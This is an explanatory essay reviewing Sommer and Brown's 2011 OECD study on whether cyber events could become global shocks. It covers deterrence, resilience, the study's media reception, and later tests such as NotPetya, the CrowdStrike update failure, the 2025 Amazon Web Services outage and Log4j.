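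A limited ceasefire in Ukraine showed an exception to the claim that aggressors have no reason to use only one class of weapon. According to CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine*, cyber attacks hit Ukraine's railways and Russian banking apps, payment systems and Internet providers within hours of an announcement restricting conventional attacks on infrastructure. A state may choose cyberweapons alone to limit escalation. These exchanges were far less intense than a war, so they do not refute the forecast, but they weaken one of the reasons for it.

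The OECD report's prediction that activists would use cyberweapons "with increasing effect" has proved less accurate. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) collected data on 358,000 website defacements and 1.7 million DDoS attacks from two months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to four months after it. Attacks on both countries rose noticeably but briefly, and there was little evidence of the high-profile actions that commentators had attributed to volunteers. The title of a follow-up on the war between Israel and Hamas, *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (2025), suggests a similar pattern.

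Public evidence about the Ukraine war is incomplete. Chatham House notes that much of the technical data is secret and that Ukraine has controlled information better than Russia has. Some Russian successes may so far be unreported, although Ukraine could hardly have hidden a nationwide collapse of its power or communications.

### From attribution to resilience

Sommer and Brown's advice on defence starts from the difficulty of attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. An investigator can find the network address of the attacking computer, but then has to persuade an Internet provider, perhaps in another country, to identify the owner, who is often another victim. Software on the owner's machine should point to the computer controlling it, but that computer may also have been hijacked. This takes too long for swift retaliation, and a suspected government can blame "patriotic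 hackers" or criminals from a third country.

Deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which has little effect on attackers who expect to remain unknown. Sommer and Brown conclude that deterrence will not work, so societies have to rely on resilience, the ability to absorb a successful attack and recover quickly.

Sommer and Brown's premise was too strong even in 2011. In explaining why long attacks are rare, they themselves assume that investigators can sometimes find the culprit. They also quote the analyst James Lewis, who doubted that advanced cybercriminals could operate without their host governments' knowledge. If he was right, a victim could put pressure on the host government without knowing exactly who carried out the attack.

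Governments now often name attackers in public. The United States, for example, has linked the group that accessed the Jerusalem cameras to a company working for Iran's intelligence ministry, as AWS notes. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that a strategy focused on defence and resilience is inadequate and that attackers must face real consequences. It argues that deterrence depends mainly on political resolve and that governments should make clear which acts will bring a response.

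Naming an attacker does not necessarily stop the attacks. Ukraine's main opponent is well known, yet the country recorded an average of 16.5 cyber incidents a day in the first half of 2025, according to figures from its cyber agency in Regard sur l'Est's *Ukraine*. Torres-Soriano, however, lists deterrence among the reasons Russian cyber operations had so little strategic effect, because the war removed much of the doubt about who was responsible. Deterrence may discourage some of the most serious attacks but have little effect on the rest.

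The claim that deterrence "does not work" is therefore too sweeping, but the case for resilience does not depend on it, because threats of retaliation cannot prevent solar flares or software faults. Governments can also pursue both deterrence and resilience. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) proposed this for the United States, including national resilience in its plan for "layered cyber deterrence".

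The case for civilian planning also holds when the attacker is unknown, because many likely targets belong to private companies. Their staff will have to respond first, and conventional military training does not prepare soldiers to do that work for them. In Ukraine, 82% of the targets in early 2025 were civilian, according to figures in Regard sur l'Est. Sommer and Brown wanted the armed forces to concentrate on protecting their own systems and understanding possible attacks, while civilian agencies prepared for failures that would affect the public.

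### Advice to governments

Sommer and Brown argue that national cybersecurity policy should serve all citizens, not just protect central government's computers. They advise officials to trace how essential services depend on one another, find the points that would be overloaded in a disaster, and add capacity there. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, for example, telecommunications traffic in Japan rose to 50 times its usual peak. They also recommend that any public service that moves entirely online either be very robust or have an alternative for its most important work.

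Sommer and Brown thought "public-private partnership" was often just an aspiration. A company's main duties are to its shareholders and customers, so its emergency plan will aim to restore its revenue, not to ensure that the wider population has food and shelter. Outsourcing adds to the problem because a contract may cover only normal demand, and in an emergency the government might have to pay whatever the contractor asked for extra help. They recommended war games to expose these tensions, and regular stress tests of power, water, telecommunications, finance and health care. Taking over a company would be a last resort, since few officials would know how to run an electricity supply.

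Sommer and Brown also wanted governments to use their purchasing power, standards and licensing to make software companies test their products properly.

The European Union has since gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024 and covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, whoever the customer is. Makers must design products securely and fix flaws during a support period, or risk fines of up to EUR 15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, but most other duties apply only from December 2027, so it is too early to judge the Act's effect on product quality. Makers of most products can assess their own compliance, which is a weaker check than the independent audits Sommer and Brown wanted for government systems.

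Educating users would also protect other people, because criminals would have fewer insecure home computers to hijack. The police could investigate only a small fraction of offences, and their specialists were expensive to train and easily tempted into better-paid private jobs. Sommer and Brown suggested promotion and rewards for technical skill, and better forensic tools. They called for research into software testing, the economics of security, how disasters spread, and protection against solar flares.

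Sommer and Brown urged governments to help fund computer emergency response teams (CERTs) abroad, which they thought were most likely to avert or contain a large Internet failure. They also wanted more countries to join the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which sets common definitions of computer crimes and requires its parties to help each other with investigations. Thirty states had ratified it when Sommer and Brown wrote. Russia and China objected that it might let foreign police act across borders without local consent, and Russia wanted a UN treaty instead.

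By 2025 about 80 states had joined the convention, but Russia and China had not. The UN General Assembly adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. More than 60 parties signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and the EU but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The treaty could bring Russia and China into the wider cooperation that Sommer and Brown hoped for. But human rights groups fear that its provisions on sharing electronic evidence, which cover many kinds of serious crime, will help governments pursue their critics.

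Sommer and Brown had little hope for a treaty limiting cyberweapons themselves, because compliance would be almost impossible to check. UN members have kept discussing state behaviour in cyberspace, first in a working group from 2021 to 2025 and then through a new Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference 2025* (2026) discusses.

The report also called for work to strengthen BGP. An attack on BGP was one of the few events it identified as a possible global shock. Networks traditionally trusted each other's announcements about which Internet addresses they could reach. The holder of a block of addresses can now publish a digitally signed record of the network entitled to announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. By 2024 these records covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still widely used Internet address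 system. But they help only if other networks check them, and they confirm only where a route should end, so an attacker can still forge the path to it. Progress has been slow partly because, as Sommer and Brown warned, such changes need wide agreement.

Sommer and Brown firmly advised against an Internet "off" switch, a version of which came before the US Senate in June 2010. The Internet has no centre to switch off. A government could filter traffic at the main switches on its own territory, but it would struggle to keep even doctors online, because most of them use the same local connections as everyone else.

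## How has the report been used, and how has its main claim fared since 2011?

In January 2011, journalists took two quite different stories from Sommer and Brown's study. One was that people had exaggerated the danger of cyberwar, and the other was that a computer failure during some other disaster could make that disaster much worse.

### "Over-hyped" or a "perfect storm"?

The BBC reported in *Risks of cyber war 'over-hyped' says OECD study* that most of the attacks people called cyberwar did not deserve the name. Sommer complained to the BBC that people used "cyberwar" for espionage and for hacktivists' blockades of websites, and lumped routine viruses together with determined attempts to disrupt critical infrastructure. He compared the hacktivists to Greenpeace in a press article that the Infowarrior mailing list circulated as *Apocalypse in Cyberspace?*

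The BBC's article mentioned the danger of a solar flare and the advice that governments plan ahead, but it left out the combinations of events that Sommer and Brown had told policymakers to worry about. It also presented it as reassuring that most cyber incidents are local. Sommer and Brown said that most events would be local and brief, but they also warned of "significant and growing risks of localised misery and loss".

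Bloggers simplified the study further. In *Cyberwar is Overhyped*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2011) wrote that an OECD report had found the threat of cyberwar grossly exaggerated, and added that he had said so himself. Techdirt's *OECD: Concept Of Cyberwar Is Overhyped* welcomed support from "a rather respectable organization". Both posts relied on the OECD's authority, although the study's title page carried a disclaimer.

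Some outlets treated the study as one side of an argument. Physics Today's *Expert plays down threat of cyberwar* (2011), which summarised a New Scientist article, set Sommer's criticism of "scare stories" against the computing writer James Martin's warning that an attack on the American power grid would wreak havoc on the economy. Their views may be compatible, since a blackout could do great damage to the United States without causing a global shock.

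The trade press was more likely than general news outlets to report the warnings, though some general outlets did too. Silicon UK's *Coordinated Cyber-Attack Could Create ‘Perfect Storm’* put the danger of combined events in its headline, and Information Age quoted the same passage. Infosecurity Magazine's *OECD report outlines risks of cyber warfare* and the summary of Sommer and Brown on the Oxford Internet Institute's website both included the warning about local harm. In general news, Glasse (2011), in *OECD Security Report*, told Voice of America's audience that coordinated or combined attacks could have serious consequences.

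Brown kept to the report's main finding when he discussed it in May 2011. In the Oxford Internet Institute's recorded talk *G20* (2011), he ranked cyber threats well below pandemics and failures of the financial system.

### The OECD's final report

The OECD published the project's final report, also called *Future Global Shocks*, later in 2011. The four case studies in its chapter on assessing risks were cyber risk, pandemics, financial crises and geomagnetic storms. According to Marien, *Future Global Shocks* kept both the main finding and the "perfect storm" warning. The OECD also acknowledged that nobody could measure the full disruption caused by cyber attacks, which made it hard to gather evidence that they could amount to a global shock.

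But Sommer and Brown wrote about cyber "events", which include accidents, whereas the final report said only that a single cyber "attack" was highly unlikely to become a global shock. *Beyond data breaches* (Healey, 2014) quotes the two scenarios that the OECD still thought could cause a global shock. In the first, attackers exploit an unknown flaw in the Internet's basic protocols, and nobody can quickly agree on a remedy. In the second, highly skilled attackers use a series of zero-days against critical infrastructure and do not care if they suffer too. Neither scenario covers accidents, which have since caused some of the largest computer failures.

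The final report also included the more alarming claim that an attack on about 5% of highly connected sites could break the Internet into small, unconnected islands. Sommer and Brown had thought it unlikely that anyone could make the whole Internet collapse.

The 5% figure comes from the theory of scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many connections and most other points have few. Healey explains that such a network can lose up to 80% of its points at random and keep working, because most of them matter little, but that removing 5 to 15% of the hubs at once can bring it down. However, John Doyle and colleagues had disputed this picture of the Internet in a 2005 paper, arguing that the routers with the most connections tend to sit near the edge, where each serves many customers. Destroying one would cut off those customers but leave the core intact. The 5% figure is therefore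 weak evidence against Sommer and Brown.

### What counts as "systemic"?

Later writers asked much the same question as Sommer and Brown but often used a lower threshold. Healey, writing for Zurich Insurance and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was an exception because he took his definition of a global shock from the OECD's final report.

He agreed that causing a catastrophe with a single attack would be extraordinarily difficult. He found that attacks over 25 years had either spread widely and soon passed, or lasted a long time and hit a narrow target. But he expected global shocks to become more frequent because the economy's dependence on the Internet was growing so quickly.

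Healey called the problem "cyber sub-prime". Before 2008, banks had assessed their risks one at a time and missed how those risks were linked. Healey argued that companies were making the same mistake with computers. A careful company might spread its work among four contractors without knowing that all four used the same cloud provider. If that provider failed, the damage could spread to logistics firms, then to manufacturers that kept little stock, and then to the rest of the economy.

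This is a good account of how risks can become concentrated without anyone noticing, but it is less convincing as a forecast of a crisis like that of 2008. Mortgage losses left banks unable to meet their obligations, whereas cloud services usually return after an outage. To describe a "Lehman moment", Healey had to imagine a provider whose customers had their data on Friday and had lost it by Monday. Zurich also had a commercial interest, since insurers sell cover against cyber losses and the paper recommended buying it.

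Healey thought the OECD's two scenarios underestimated complexity. He noted that experts on nuclear plants and spacecraft had guarded against single causes of failure but overlooked the possibility of several failures at once. His criticism of the scenarios is fair, but Sommer and Brown's main warning was about combined events.

The World Economic Forum's *Understanding Systemic Cyber Risk* (2016) used a less demanding definition. It required an event at one part of a critical infrastructure system to disrupt services there and in related parts, with significant harm to public health or safety, the economy or national security. Serious harm to one country would be enough, but isolated data breaches did not count, however costly. The Forum thought that no event had yet met even this standard.

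The Forum also described how an attacker might alter data secretly. If the victim could not tell when the changes began, it would not know which backup to trust. Sommer and Brown's reasons for containment do not fully cover this danger. They thought recovery would often be quick because a cyber event damages only software or data, which the victim can restore.

Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared the competing definitions. The US government's cybersecurity agency looks for threats to the United States. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the EU's financial system, looks for financial incidents that could seriously harm the wider economy. Many insurers call a risk systemic if they cannot insure it, and one, AIG, used the term for anything that could affect many companies at once.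 The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, might therefore count as systemic for the US agency but not for a financial regulator. (Ransomware locks a victim's data and demands payment for its release.)

Forscey and colleagues cite Sommer and Brown only for the background point that shared technologies tie organisations together. They independently reached the same conclusion about the past, that no single cyber event had come close to the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19. But they rejected the 2011 finding as a guide to the long term, predicting that a national or global catastrophe would eventually happen.

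### The largest tests

Three failures and one surge in traffic show how the report's main claim has held up. The loss estimates cover different groups of victims, so they are not directly comparable.

| Event | Spread | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukraine and many multinational companies | Hours to spread; days or weeks to repair | USD 10 billion in total |
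| COVID-19 lockdowns, from March 2020 | Worldwide | Months of higher traffic | No general Internet failure |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | Faulty update withdrawn in 78 minutes; days to repair | USD 5.4 billion for large US companies |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Online services in many countries | About 15 hours | USD 38-581 million in insured losses |

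NotPetya was malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It reached its first victims through Ukrainian tax software, then spread through the networks of international companies. The Danish shipping group Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

Maersk also nearly lost the backups it needed. The servers that controlled access to its network kept copies of one another's data, and NotPetya wiped all but one of them. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it. Sommer and Brown had expected damage to be contained partly because of backups, but backups on the same network can fail together. Even so, world trade continued, and Maersk's chairman said that the company's volumes fell by only about 20% because staff did much of the work by hand.

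Residential networks coped with the lockdowns, despite the American forecast that home workers and schoolchildren would overload them in a pandemic. In *The Lockdown Effect*, Anja Feldmann and colleagues (2020) found that traffic at the networks they studied rose by 15-20% within about a week, mostly outside the usual peak hours. Netflix and YouTube also reduced their video quality in Europe. Sommer and Brown had suggested a similar remedy for a cable failure, when Internet providers might have to limit video streaming. Forscey and colleagues judged the Internet "remarkably resilient" under the strain.

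Hurricane Maria had a much worse result in Puerto Rico in 2017. Forscey and colleagues note that Internet and telephone problems there lasted more than a year. This was one of the combinations that Sommer and Brown feared, a disaster that damages communications just when rescuers need them. It was a prolonged local catastrophe but not a global shock, which fits the "low" ratings in their second appendix.

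The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the company, which makes security software that monitors computers for signs of attack, sent customers a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The loss estimate in the table, by the insurance analysts Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

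Sommer and Brown had expected widespread security software to help contain cyber events, but in this case it was the shared weakness. Forscey and colleagues call this pattern "contagion", in which identical components fail together without needing a chain reaction. Sommer and Brown mostly analyse cascades, and rerouting traffic around a failed system does not help when thousands of organisations have installed the same faulty file.

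The Amazon failure began in northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025, when two automated processes interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the address records for a widely used database service. Engineers corrected the record within about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database took much of the next day to recover. The failure disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website. The loss estimate comes from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers.

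All three failures crossed continents, so they met the geographic part of the OECD's later definition. They fell well short of the events Sommer and Brown used as their standard. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, a loss of roughly USD 2.5 trillion, or about 250 times the estimated cost of NotPetya. Recovery from the three failures also did not depend on governments agreeing on a joint response, as it does in a global shock. The companies and their customers did most of the repairs.

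Longer records support the same conclusion. In work published in 2024, the cyber insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998 and estimated their combined cost at about USD 310 billion, adjusted for inflation. Some of the most expensive, such as the MyDoom email worm of 2004, came before the OECD report. The older estimates deserve caution, because Sommer and Brown had found that few such figures came with an explanation of their assumptions. The International Monetary Fund concluded in April 2024 that cyber incidents had not yet been systemic for the financial sector, but that extreme losses had more than quadrupled in size since 2017, to USD 2.5 billion.

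### Fewer substitutes

Sommer and Brown expected containment partly because a rival could often take over some of a failed organisation's essential work. This is harder when the rival uses the same supplier. By 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60% of the cloud infrastructure market, according to Synergy Research Group. Moving a complicated service to a second provider during a 15-hour outage is seldom practical, even for a customer that pays for spare capacity there.

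Sommer and Brown warned that a large cloud facility without enough redundancy could become a single point of failure, at a time when the cloud market was worth only about USD 17 billion a year. They also thought that a big provider might protect data better than a small company could. But none of their 20 scenarios covers the failure of a cloud provider, so they never rated an event that is now one of the more obvious potential causes of a widespread outage.

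The Amazon failure partly supports both sides. Customers could not easily switch to another provider, but most of Amazon's other regions kept working, and companies that had paid to run in several regions were better protected. Regulators have begun to treat the largest providers as a shared risk. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as critical to the financial sector and placed them under direct oversight. In 2014 Healey had proposed something similar for the most important Internet organisations.

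An outage at Facebook in October 2021 showed how repairs can depend on the system that has failed. Forscey and colleagues recount that a mistaken maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres. In response, its address servers withdrew the announcements that the rest of the Internet used to find them. The failure also locked out the staff who had to fix it, and service took six hours to return.

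### Slower repairs

Sommer and Brown also relied on the observation that remedies for new flaws had usually appeared within a few days. That is often still true, but a remedy does nothing until people install it. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had fixed the main Windows flaw it used, but many computers lacked the fix. The malware could also steal passwords and use them to enter computers that had the fix. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers one by one.

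Log4j, a small piece of free software used in a vast number of products, caused a problem that unfolded more slowly. After Chinese researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in November 2021, volunteers took two weeks to release a fix, then had to issue two more. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, and Forscey and colleagues report that experts expected the repair work to take years. Yet a month after the disclosure, no very large attacks using the flaw were known.

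Software built into equipment is usually harder to update than software on a personal computer. Sommer and Brown noted one exception to quick repair, a fixed default password in some Siemens control equipment. The weakness became known in July 2010, and nobody could remove it at once.

A larger case followed in 2019, when researchers disclosed flaws in VxWorks, an operating system used in aviation and industrial machinery. Forscey and colleagues estimate that the flaws affected more than 200 million devices. Months later, the same flaws turned up in five more products, surprising the manufacturers and their customers.

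Healey wrote in 2014 that even for ordinary software, most organisations took weeks to install a new fix, while the best took days. He recommended a limit of 48 hours. Such a deadline works only for software that an organisation knows it has, and the owners of products containing Log4j or VxWorks often did not know it was there.
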